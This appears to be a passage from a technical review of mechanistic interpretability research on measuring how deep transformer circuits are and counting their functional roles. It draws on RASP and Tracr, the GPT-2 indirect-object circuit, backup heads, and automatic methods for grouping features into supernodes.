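To check whether a depth measure works, we need circuits whose depth we already know. One way to get them is to write the algorithm first and build a transformer that runs it.

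*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A *select* operation compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that satisfy a condition, much as queries and keys do. An *aggregate* operation averages the values at the selected positions, as an attention head does. Other operations work on each position separately, as an MLP does. Each aggregation must come in a later layer than everything it uses, so the program determines the number of layers.

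A program that reverses a text, for example, needs two layers. The first layer finds the text's length by averaging a sequence that is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere. For "hey" the average is 1/3, so the length is 3. The second layer uses the length to copy to each position the token at the opposite position. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on this task and got an average accuracy of 99.9% with two layers and 23.1% with one. Doubling the heads and the vector length in the one-layer model raised its accuracy only to 41.2%.

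The depth of a program is only an upper bound on the depth its task needs. The RASP program for sorting has two layers, but trained transformers with one layer reached 99.0% accuracy, or 99.9% with twice the heads. They appear to have relied on the small alphabet, which lets one head count how often each token occurs and each position compute its sorted token from the counts.

A RASP program gives a plan of heads and layers but no weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns RASP programs into weights. Tracr represents the program as a graph of operations and translates each operation into an attention or MLP block. It uses the longest path from the input to each operation to help choose that operation's layer, then assembles the weights. A researcher can run a circuit-discovery method on the compiled model and compare the depth of the resulting circuit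 with the longest path in the original program.

The correct answer for this test is the depth of the program, not the number of blocks in the model. One of Lindner and colleagues' programs calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". An MLP marks each "x" and an attention head averages the marks, so the longest chain has two components. The compiled model has four blocks because its architecture alternates attention and MLPs and always starts with attention. The first and last blocks do nothing, so a measure that gives this model a depth of 4 instead of 2 is counting empty blocks.

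Compiled models are also easier to analyze than trained ones. Tracr gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, so unrelated components don't interfere. Lindner and colleagues made the models more realistic by compressing the stream into fewer dimensions, but this can change the computation. A compressed sorting model was almost perfectly accurate, yet its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. It stored each token's target position as a single number instead of a separate dimension for each possible position. Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled models a "minimum bar", which seems right for depth measures too. A measure that fails on Tracr models is unlikely to work on a language model, but passing doesn't show that it will.

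### Do language models chain their steps?

Trained language models may not use their many layers for long chains of reasoning, and may instead spread one step over many layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) tests this mainly on Llama 3.1 70B, using ten maths word problems for most experiments.

Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model had large effects on later layers. Layers in the second half depended much less on one another, although they mattered just as much for the model's predictions. When they skipped a late layer only at earlier tokens, the computations at later tokens barely changed. They concluded that the second half mostly refines the prediction for the current token and doesn't produce intermediate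 results for later use.

They then looked for signs that harder problems use more depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced the residual stream at one token and layer with an average, to see how many layers depended on that token's information. On an arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the model. If the model had solved the problem one step at a time, the tokens for later steps should have mattered until later layers.

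For a broader test, they calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. The score didn't increase with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of facts needed to answer a question. They used 20 examples for each level of difficulty.

This score is a weak test of composition depth because it measures where the important layers are, not how many steps they form. If every layer in a chain matters equally, a two-step chain through layers 10 and 20 has a score of 15, and so does a six-step chain through layers 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. The k-hop results suggest another problem. If a model can combine steps in parallel, a question with twice as many steps may need only one more layer, which would be hard to detect with 20 examples. I find the skipping and replacement experiments, which don't rely on the score, more persuasive.

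Csordás and colleagues also found evidence of chaining in Llama, where some pairs of layers built directly on each other in patterns that resembled induction heads. When they trained smaller models from scratch on maths problems, later steps of the calculation used deeper layers, though they examined only four examples. Fine-tuning a Llama model on these problems mostly did not produce this effect. Transformers can therefore learn to chain steps across layers, but general language training may not encourage it much.

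Later work is similarly divided. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that larger models use about the same proportion of their layers as smaller ones, and that harder tasks don't increase the number used. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that early layers tend to guess common tokens and later layers refine the guess. But in their experiments, when the answer to a factual question had several tokens, the first needed more layers than the rest. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) describes a similar pattern of refinement in 26 protein models, where a subset of the layers did most of the useful computation.

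*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) gives the clearest evidence on the other side. It tested models on chains of relations of different lengths and found that they used more layers to combine information from different tokens when the chains were longer. Among fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models, the effect was strongest in those trained without any attempt to preserve their general language ability. This fits the results from Csordás and colleagues' small maths models, since in both cases the models most specialized in a task showed the most chaining.

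Spreading a computation over more layers could also distort comparisons between models. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has fewer layers. Layers at the same relative depth, such as halfway through each model, matched best. They took this to mean that the larger model mostly does the same computation in smaller steps. If so, its circuit for a task could have a longer chain than the smaller model's without containing more ideas, as with the path of seven Copenhagen features in the per-layer attribution graph.

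## What functional roles does a circuit contain, and how are they counted?

A long chain can repeat one idea at every step, so its depth doesn't show how many different things a reader has to learn. Counting functional roles measures this more directly, but the total depends on what researchers treat as the same role.

The best-studied example is the circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that the model scores the right name higher than the wrong one on 99.3% of such prompts. The paper explains this behavior with 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, sorted into seven classes.

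### Tracing the circuit back from the answer

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching, which measures a head's effect on a chosen target, excluding any effect that passes through other heads. They ran the model on a normal prompt and on a copy with three unrelated names. Then they reran the normal prompt with the other heads held fixed, replacing what the head sends to the target with its value from the copy. If this reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", the connection mattered. They measured this preference as a logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one.

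With the output as the target, three heads in layers 9 and 10 clearly helped the model give the right answer. They attend to "Mary" from the end of the prompt. To check whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called the three heads name movers. Two other heads have the same attention pattern but lower the score of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues called these negative name movers and speculated that they protect the model from being confidently wrong.

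Wang and colleagues next looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries and found four in layers 7 and 8, which attend to the second "John". Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John". The four are called S-inhibition heads because they normally inhibit attention to the subject of the sentence. They pass on two signals, one for the repeated name and one for the position where it first appeared. The position signal had more than twice the effect of the name signal.

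The S-inhibition heads never attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from earlier heads. Wang and colleagues found four such heads by patching the connections into the S-inhibition heads' values, and divided them by attention pattern. The duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first, while the induction heads attend to "went", the word after the first "John". An induction head normally promotes the word it attends to, but in this circuit its output serves as a pointer to the first "John". Patching the connections into the S-inhibition heads' keys added three heads with less distinct attention patterns, which Wang and colleagues called a "fuzzy" duplicate-token head and two fuzzy induction heads. Two previous-token heads, which affect the induction heads' keys at "went", complete this part of the circuit.

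Wang and colleagues discovered the last class when they removed all three name movers to check that they hadn't missed any. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had compensated. From the heads not already in another class, they chose the eight with the largest direct effect after the removal and called them backup name movers. They describe their cut-off, an effect of at least 2%, as arbitrary.

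| Role | Heads (layer.head) | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at "went" that the word before it was "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Use that record to locate the first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Locate the first "John" directly |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Keep the name movers from attending to "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
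| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Copy names if the name movers are missing |

Tests outside the task, on random tokens, support some of these labels. The two previous-token heads attended to the preceding token more than any other heads in the model. Heads 3.0 and 0.1 were among the three that attended most to earlier copies of the current token, but the fuzzy duplicate-token head, 0.10, did not behave this way.

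The longest chain of roles runs from a previous-token head to an induction head, an S-inhibition head, a name mover and the output. Its depth is 4 counting heads, or 5 counting edges from the input to the output. The chain uses all three kinds of composition, since the previous-token head affects the induction head's keys, the induction head affects the S-inhibition head's values, and the S-inhibition head affects the name mover's queries. An attribution graph with frozen attention would show only the last step, the name mover copying "Mary".

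A graph of individual heads could have a longer chain than the graph of roles, because some later backup and negative heads depend on earlier heads of the same classes. The seven roles also leave out the MLP blocks. GPT-2 small can still do the task when almost any single MLP is removed, but it fails when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed.

### Seven is one of several possible counts

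Wang and colleagues also summarize the circuit in three steps. The duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads identify the names so far, the S-inhibition heads remove any that appear twice, and the name movers and their backups output the one that is left. The summary omits the negative name movers because they work against the answer.

Several counts between and beyond these are also reasonable. Four of the eight backup heads behave much like ordinary name movers, so the two classes could be merged. But two others attend equally to both names, one prefers the first "John", and one attends to the second "John". Someone who cares about these differences would split the backup heads into four roles. The duplicate-token and induction heads find the first "John" in different ways but supply the same information to the S-inhibition heads, so they could count as one role or two.

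| Rule for grouping the 26 heads | Roles |
|---|---|
| Use the three steps of the verbal summary, ignoring the negative name movers | 3 |
| Merge backups with name movers, and duplicate-token heads with induction heads | 5 |
| Merge backups with name movers | 6 |
| Use Wang and colleagues' classes | 7 |
| Give the fuzzy heads roles of their own | 9 |
| Also split the backups into four kinds | 12 |

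The number of roles can also depend on whether heads are counted separately at each position where they act. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) inserts the sentence "Mary was happy" into the prompt, so that both names appear twice. The heads that detect repetition then act at the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", helping the right answer at one position and hurting it at the other. A rule that assigns roles by position would count the previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads twice, which raises the total from seven to ten.

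The count also depends on how complete the circuit has to be. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller circuit with 13 heads and five roles, which left out the backup heads, the negative name movers and the fuzzy heads. It matched the model's normal performance about as well as the full circuit. However, its incompleteness was easier to show, because removing certain heads broke the smaller circuit but not the model. A researcher who only wants to explain normal behaviour could therefore report half as many heads and two fewer roles.

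### Three tests for sameness

Each of these rules depends on some definition of when two heads have the same role. Possible tests are whether the heads have the same attention pattern, whether ablating them has the same effect, and whether they have the same kinds of connections. These tests give different answers for several pairs of classes in this circuit.

| Pair of classes | Attention pattern | Effect of ablation | Connections |
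|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover and negative name mover | Same | Opposite | Same, unless edges have signs |
| Name mover and the four most similar backups | Similar | Different until the name movers are gone | Probably the same |
| Duplicate-token and induction | Different | Similar | Different, since only induction heads need previous-token heads |

Attention patterns are the easiest to check, but they show only where a head reads from. Grouping heads by attention pattern alone would put name movers and negative name movers in one role, although they have opposite effects on the answer.

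Ablation measures how much a head contributes, but heads on the same chain can have similar effects while doing different jobs. The full circuit's logit difference of about 3.1 fell to 0.97 without the induction heads, 0.60 without the duplicate-token heads, and 0.24 without the S-inhibition heads. Each class matters, but the S-inhibition heads do a different job from the other two. Wang and colleagues had to examine changes in the name movers' attention to identify that job.

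They combined all three tests. They found candidate heads through connections to heads they had already identified, separated some of them by attention pattern, and then designed experiments to check each proposed role. This is sensible for explaining one circuit, but it makes the number of roles hard to compare with the number someone else finds in another circuit.

### Regular equivalence

The test based on connections has a precise version from social network analysis, called regular equivalence. Two doctors at different hospitals may have no patients or colleagues in common, but they occupy the same position because each has ties to patients, nurses and managers.

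An assignment of roles to a circuit's nodes is regular if any two nodes with the same role receive edges from the same set of roles and send edges to the same set of roles. The two nodes don't need to share any neighbours or have the same number of edges. Structural equivalence is stricter and requires them to have exactly the same neighbours.

Giving every node its own role always satisfies the definition, so the useful solution is the one with the fewest roles. To find it, we give the input and output their own roles and put all other nodes in one role. We then split any role whose nodes differ in the roles they receive edges from or send edges to, and repeat until no such role remains.

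A simplified version of the indirect-object circuit shows how this works. It has two previous-token heads (P1 and P2), two induction heads (N1 and N2), one duplicate-token head (D), two S-inhibition heads (H1 and H2) and two name movers (M1 and M2). The edges are:

- input → P1, P2 and D
- P1 → N1 → H1 → M1 → output
- P2 → N2 → H2 → M2 → output
- D → H1 and H2

| Round | Groups |
|---|---|
| Start | {P1, P2, D, N1, N2, H1, H2, M1, M2} |
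| 1 | {P1, P2, D}, {N1, N2, H1, H2}, {M1, M2} |
| 2 | {P1, P2, D}, {N1, N2}, {H1, H2}, {M1, M2} |
| 3 | {P1, P2}, {D}, {N1, N2}, {H1, H2}, {M1, M2} |

The first round separates the nodes that receive edges from the input, the nodes that send edges to the output, and the rest. The second round separates H1 and H2 from N1 and N2 because only H1 and H2 send edges to name movers. The third separates D from P1 and P2 because D sends edges to S-inhibition heads instead of induction heads. A fourth round changes nothing, so the nine heads have five roles. These roles match the labels we started with, although the method used only the edges. Structural equivalence would give nine roles, because no two heads have exactly the same neighbours.

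The method's weakness is that small errors in the graph can spread. If the edge from D to H2 is slightly too weak to survive pruning, H1 receives edges from two roles and H2 from only one, so they no longer share a role. Since N1 feeds H1 and N2 feeds H2, the induction heads separate too, followed by the previous-token heads. The name movers separate for the same reason. Losing one of the 13 edges therefore raises the number of roles from five to nine, one for each head. Circuits from real searches often gain or lose edges when researchers resample the prompts, so an exact version of this test is probably too fragile for them. A practical version would have to tolerate small differences between nodes.

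Regular equivalence also doesn't account for what the edges do, so it would merge the name movers with the negative name movers unless we labelled each edge as raising or lowering a score. It differs from grouping heads that are strongly connected to one another, since one such group in Wang's communication map contains all five induction heads and two of the three name movers.

### Do backup heads have a role of their own?

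Backup heads are hard to identify with the ablation test because they appear to do little until something else fails. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head under any score based on examining heads one at a time in the intact model. They therefore ablate each head twice, once in the normal model and once after removing the name movers, and rank heads by how much their effect grows.

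On the indirect-object circuit, Gong and colleagues' method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. To check that the method wasn't just detecting heads that react to any damage, they removed other sets of three heads, which did about as much harm as removing the name movers. The figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than guessing. So the eight backup heads seem to be connected specifically with the name movers' job. The method only works if someone has already identified that job, so it can find more heads for a known role but can't produce a list of roles.

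Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that a backup switches on at all. They varied the strength of an earlier component's signal gradually instead of removing it outright. Let λ be the signal's strength, where 1 is normal, 0 means the signal carries no information about the right answer, and −1 means that it favours the wrong one. They propose that a later component's contribution to the right answer is

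E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the earlier component and γ is a fixed number. If γ is negative, they call the later component a counterweight.

For example, suppose a head contributes 1.0 on its own and has a γ of −0.9. In the normal model it contributes 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1, so it looks almost irrelevant. If we remove the signal, λ falls to 0 and the head contributes 1.0. Comparing only these two conditions would suggest that the head is a backup that switches on only when the signal is gone, even though it follows the same rule in both. With half the signal removed, it would contribute 0.55, whereas a true emergency backup might still contribute almost nothing.

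Ahmad and colleagues tested this mainly on a task where four larger models judged whether statements were true. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. This is decent evidence against a sudden switch for those seven heads, but the other three remain unexplained, and other smooth curves might fit as well as a line.

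If Ahmad and colleagues are right, "backup" describes what happens in an ablation experiment better than it describes a separate role. It might also make sense to group some backup heads with the negative name movers. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, both negative heads became less harmful to the right answer, and head 10.7 began to help it, as we would expect if the negative heads normally offset the name movers.

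Some of the compensation after an ablation comes from sources other than heads taking over the lost job. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) examined heads that retrieve information in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. After ten of these heads were removed, the model recovered 0.97 logits of the resulting drop. About half of this, 0.51, came from a net change in the output of other heads and MLP layers. The rest came from heads that normally suppress copying and from the final normalization of the residual stream. Counting every component that changes after an ablation as a backup would therefore overstate the number of backups.

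### Redundancy as an OR gate

Wang and colleagues used an example to explain why redundancy is a problem for circuit discovery. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and gives the right answer if either one works. Each circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour, so a search for the smallest faithful circuit will find one and discard the other.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) developed this example into a classification of edges. When several nodes feed one receiver, their edges can work in three ways. In an AND gate, the receiver stops working if any input is missing. In an OR gate, it keeps working as long as one input remains. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes a share of the effect.

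Running two searches distinguishes the AND, OR and ADDER gates. The first starts with a normal run and corrupts edges, and the second starts with a corrupted run and restores them. Corrupting one input to an OR gate does almost nothing, but restoring one is enough to make the gate work, so only the second search finds OR edges. Only the first search finds AND edges, and both find ADDER edges. The two searches need to return about the same number of edges, or some ADDER edges will be misclassified.

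In GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, removing one edge from an OR gate had little effect, as the definition predicts, and removing two edges from an AND gate did about as much damage as removing one. Chen, Zhu and colleagues also report that OR gates typically connect alternative paths for the same function, while AND gates often connect paths for different functions that are all necessary.

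This suggests a rule for counting roles, although they didn't propose it for that purpose. Components that feed an OR gate can substitute for one another, so they could share a role, while components that feed an AND gate should have separate roles. The rule would merge the backup heads with the name movers if they do form an OR gate. It doesn't settle how to count the inputs to an ADDER gate, which might all do the same job or do different jobs that happen to affect the output in the same direction.

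Role counts may also be more stable than lists of heads when a circuit contains OR gates, because a search that keeps a different input to the gate on each run still finds the same role.

### Reuse on other tasks

A role is more useful if it applies beyond the circuit where researchers first identified it, and early evidence that roles do this was encouraging. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Medium as well, then studied a task that looks very different. The prompt lists three objects of different colours, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them.

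The two circuits shared 25 of the 32 heads that appeared in either. In both tasks, duplicate-token and induction heads detect a repeated word, and name movers, which copy colours in the colour task, produce the answer. Between these steps, the colour task uses three heads that collect information about which object the question mentions, in place of the three S-inhibition heads and the negative name mover. Merullo and colleagues call these three heads content gatherers. When they stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell from about 50% to 35%, close to the accuracy of choosing randomly among the three colours.

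The S-inhibition heads were still active in the colour task, but they attended to all the colours, including the correct one, and slightly hurt performance. Merullo and colleagues then forced these heads and the negative name mover to attend only to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the name movers paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the indirect-object circuit. The heads could therefore perform their usual function on the new task, but they weren't receiving the right input. Whether they have an inhibition role in the colour circuit depends on whether a role is defined by what a head can do or by what it does on that task.

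This reuse reduces how much a reader has to learn. Someone who already understands the indirect-object circuit needs to learn only one new role, the content gatherer, to follow the main steps of the colour circuit. Counting each circuit's roles separately would miss this overlap. But Merullo and colleagues note that the GPT-2 small circuit for naming a later year shares essentially no heads or behaviours with the indirect-object circuit.

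The same label can also refer to different behaviour in different models. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers attend to all the names. In GPT-2 Medium, the negative name mover attends only to the second mention of the wrong name, and it contributes more to the right answer than any other head. The role can be described as hedging in GPT-2 small but not in GPT-2 Medium.

### The same heads on altered prompts

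Nainani and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts where the three-step summary can't work. Inserting "Mary was happy" makes both names appear twice, so removing every repeated name leaves nothing to output. The model still gives "Mary" a higher probability than the other name about 89% of the time. Someone who knew only the three steps would not have predicted this, so the shortest list of roles sacrifices some accuracy.

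The original circuit did even better than the full model on these prompts, with a logit difference of 2.72 against 2.12. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits, which is to ablate every path outside the circuit. The original circuit contains no path from the second "Mary" to the duplicate-token heads, so it detects only that "John" is repeated, which happens to give the right answer. In the full model, these heads detect both repetitions.

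When Nainani and colleagues searched for a new circuit for these prompts, they found the same 26 heads, with 120 edges instead of 110. With a third "Mary" in the prompt, they again found the same heads, with 130 edges. The number of head classes also stayed the same in both cases.

Most of the heads kept their original functions. One exception was S-inhibition head 8.6, which in the full model divided its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", so it no longer clearly favoured the right answer. The two previous-token heads, which had seemed interchangeable, also differed. Head 4.11 treated both names alike, while 2.2 attended mainly to whichever name came first in the prompt. Nainani and colleagues suggest that 2.2 helps determine which name the model suppresses. The original prompts didn't require that choice, so they would have given a researcher no reason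 to assign 2.2 a separate role.

More recent work suggests that reuse is less reliable than these results implied. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compared 21 pairs of circuits for variants of the indirect-object task in three models. The variants changed the number of people, the syntax, or the type of name. Each circuit worked on the other's prompts in only three pairs. In 14 pairs only one circuit worked on the other's prompts, and in the remaining four neither did. These results are compatible with those of Nainani and colleagues, because two circuits can contain the same heads and still fail on each other's prompts if they lack a few necessary edges. But a list of roles from one type of prompt may be incomplete or wrong for another.

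A single circuit can also contain roles that never work together. The same paper mixed arithmetic problems with questions about which object was in which box, then searched for one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. This combined circuit worked well on both tasks, although the circuit found for each task alone failed on the other. The combined circuit shared 15% of its edges with only the arithmetic circuit and 55% with only the box circuit.

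*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes from the earlier studies that neither reuse nor its failure should be assumed in a new setting. It found partial reuse of heads between symbolic and ordinary-language versions of a task. Both versions required a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads might have been weighing the evidence or merely producing the answer, which are different roles.

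## Can roles be found and counted automatically?

Wang and colleagues needed a long series of experiments to sort 26 attention heads into seven roles by hand. The job is much bigger for attribution graphs, because a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes, many of which mean nearly the same thing.

Ameisen and colleagues looked for a single feature that promotes the word "during". They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with this word, but no feature was active on all twelve. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and features became more specific as the transcoder grew. The number of "during" nodes in a graph therefore depends partly on how many features the researchers trained.

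To deal with this, Ameisen and colleagues group related features by hand into supernodes and treat each one as a single unit. They generally want the members of a supernode to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. Beyond that, they group features by similar contexts, similar effects on the output or similar edges, depending on the claim they want to illustrate. Their "Michael Jordan" supernode includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the name, because only its response to the name matters on that prompt.

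They describe the manual step as "labor-intensive" and say it "likely loses information". They also tried clustering features automatically, by the directions in which the features write or by the edges of the graph, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. More recent methods instead use a feature's causes and effects, its behaviour on test prompts, or a written description of it.

### Grouping by causes and effects

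*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces a circuit of individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and builds an attribution profile for each neuron. The profile is two lists of numbers. One records how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other records how much the neuron contributed to the score of each likely next token.

To compare two neurons on a prompt, they calculate the cosine similarity of the input lists, a, and of the output lists, c. They set negative values to zero and take the harmonic mean:

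similarity = 2ac / (a + c)

They then average this over all prompts on which both neurons appear in the circuit. Suppose two neurons respond to almost the same words (a = 0.9) but have quite different effects on the output (c = 0.1). The harmonic mean of a and c is 0.18, whereas the ordinary average is 0.5. If the neurons have opposite effects, their similarity is zero. A rule like this would separate the name movers from the negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit.

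Like attribution graphs with frozen attention, the profiles leave out effects that pass through a head's queries and keys.

Spectral clustering then turns the table of similarities into a few coordinates for each neuron and divides the neurons into k groups, each with similar coordinates. This groups neurons that do similar things, whether or not they are densely connected. Arora and colleagues chose k by hand, using 64 groups for a set of questions about state capitals and 20 for a set of prompts that elicit harmful medical advice.

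The baselines were standard clustering algorithms applied to the two lists joined end to end. With 64 groups, about 10% of within-group pairs from the best baseline were neurons with opposite effects, compared with 0.0% for ADAG. ADAG's groups were also much more even in size, but they were not sharply separated. Their silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when members are much closer to their own group than to any other, was 0.19 with 64 groups and 0.07 with 16.

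Ablating some of the groups clearly changes the model's output. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Ablating a group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7%. On the medical prompt, ablating 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 88%.

The labels are less reliable than these examples suggest. Ablating a group of neurons labelled "urgent medication reminders" eliminated harmful answers, but Arora and colleagues think these neurons are responsible for following instructions in general.

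### Grouping by behaviour on test prompts

Probe prompting groups features by how they respond to new prompts about the same concepts. Birardi (2025) developed the method on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*. If the original prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Wilmington, a language model writes a few related sentences, such as "The capital city of Delaware is Dover". Birardi then records which token in each sentence activates each feature most strongly, and how concentrated the activation is.

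The method has no numerical similarity between pairs of features. Fixed rules instead assign each feature one of four roles:

- **Dictionary:** the feature peaks on the same token in at least 80% of the sentences.
- **Say-X:** it is in layer 7 or later and peaks on function words such as "is", just before the word it promotes.
- **Relationship:** its activation is spread over much of the sentence.
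- **Concept:** it responds to several words with related meanings.

The rules also name each feature after a relevant word, and features with the same role and name form a supernode. Nobody chooses the number of supernodes directly, but it depends on the rules' thresholds, the test sentences and the naming scheme.

This method shows that counting supernodes is different from counting functional roles. A group that promotes "Austin" and one that promotes "capital" are two supernodes, but both have the Say-X role. The roles in the indirect-object circuit are more like Birardi's four categories than like supernodes, since a name mover has the same role whichever name it copies. The number of supernodes in an attribution graph is therefore not comparable with the seven roles in that circuit.

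The first version of the paper compared probe prompting with clustering by cosine similarity. Features within a supernode peaked on the same token 43% of the time, compared with 18% for features within a cluster. This comparison favours probe prompting because its rules use peak tokens to form the supernodes.

A 2026 revision has a better test, which uses the supernodes to change the model's answer. On a question about a city in Indiana, for example, Birardi suppresses the features for Indiana and its capital and amplifies those for Minnesota and its capital, to see whether the model answers "Saint Paul". After Birardi searched for the best intervention strength, such swaps succeeded for 43% of pairs of US states. Swaps using random features, matched for number and layer, succeeded for less than 1%. On questions about painters, the method succeeded only 11% of the time.

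Birardi also compared the automatic grouping for the Dallas question with one made by hand. The human grouping had 22 features in five supernodes, and the automatic one had 458 features in eight. Birardi used each to push the model towards "Austin" on questions about the other 49 states. This worked for 40 states with the automatic groups and 38 with the human groups. It never worked when Birardi shuffled the labels on the human-selected features, so it matters which features are grouped together. But five groups worked about as well as eight, so we can't use this test to determine how many groups the circuit has.

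### Grouping by written descriptions

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, give the whole task to a language model, GPT-5 mini. It first writes a description of each feature from five texts that strongly activate the feature and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. The grouping then has three phases:

1. The model reads descriptions of the 50 most influential features and sorts the relevant ones into named supernodes.
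2. It receives the remaining features in batches of 50 and adds them to existing supernodes, creates new ones or leaves them out.
3. It reviews the result, merging equivalent supernodes and dropping irrelevant ones.

The language model judges how similar features are, and its judgement depends on the prompt. For the Dallas question, the instructions allow it to merge features for neighbouring southern states while keeping Texas separate. The model also sets the number of groups.

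Patel and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions that require two steps, such as naming the state that contains Dallas and then its capital. Half used a US state as the intermediate step and half used a country. The method produced a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the graph contained a suitable feature, but the method failed to group it. In the third, the pruned graph contained no such feature. Suppressing the supernodes made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activation made it more likely.

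This is good evidence that the method can find an expected step. It is weaker evidence that the method can find unexpected ones, because GPT-5 mini is given the question and could probably produce a "Texas" group from that alone. Finding one correct group also doesn't show that the total number of groups is correct. On arithmetic problems, where researchers already know some of the internal structure, the labels were too coarse to capture it.

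Patel and colleagues also compared their supernodes with human ones on 15 graphs. In the feature test, a language model read a description of a supernode and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. In the text test, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activated the supernode's features.

| Grouping | Features grouped | Groups | Feature test | Text test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
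| Human | 33.7 | 6.6 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 26.9 | 7.1 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, top 200 features | 88.5 | 8.1 | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all features | 207.5 | 8.3 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Automatic, all features, no final review | 250.1 | 11.1 | 92.3% | 82.1% |
| Random | – | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The automatic groups did better than the human ones on the feature test and about equally well on the text test. The feature test probably favours the automatic groups, because it uses the same kind of description that GPT-5 mini used to form them. Human annotators may have grouped features using information that the descriptions don't mention, such as the features' edges.

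### Is the number of groups a property of the circuit?

In ADAG, the researcher chooses the number of groups, so that number would count as a measurement only if an independent test favoured it. The silhouette score was better with 64 groups than with 16, but two values can't show where the score peaks.

Birardi's four roles have a similar problem. The revised paper applied three standard clustering methods to the measurements of about 8,000 features and found 8, 10 and 13 clusters. An appendix reports that moving any threshold by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features, but the limitations section says there was no formal test of this kind, so the result needs confirmation. Even if the assignments are stable, that wouldn't be evidence that there are four roles, because the rules allow only four at any threshold.

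The most encouraging evidence comes from Patel and colleagues. When they went from the top-50 setting to all features, the number of grouped features rose almost eightfold, but the average number of groups rose only from 7.1 to 8.3. If the number of groups depended mainly on how much of the graph the method was given, it should have risen much more.

However, the procedure itself may produce some of this stability. GPT-5 mini has instructions to create new groups only rarely after the first 50 features, and skipping the final review raises the count from 8.3 to 11.1. To measure this effect, researchers could run the procedure on graphs with the feature descriptions shuffled. If it still returned about eight groups, the number would reflect the method more than the circuit. They could also test the procedure on Tracr-compiled models, whose operations are known.

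A stable count isn't enough if the groups' members change between runs. One run might divide six features into AB, CD and EF, and another into AC, BE and DF, which gives three groups both times but no pairs in common. The adjusted Rand index measures how well two groupings agree, with 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. In the revised probe-prompting paper, the index between the paper's rules and an ordinary clustering into four groups was 0.51 overall. Agreement varied widely by subject, from 0.24 for questions about paintings to 0.60 for questions about products.

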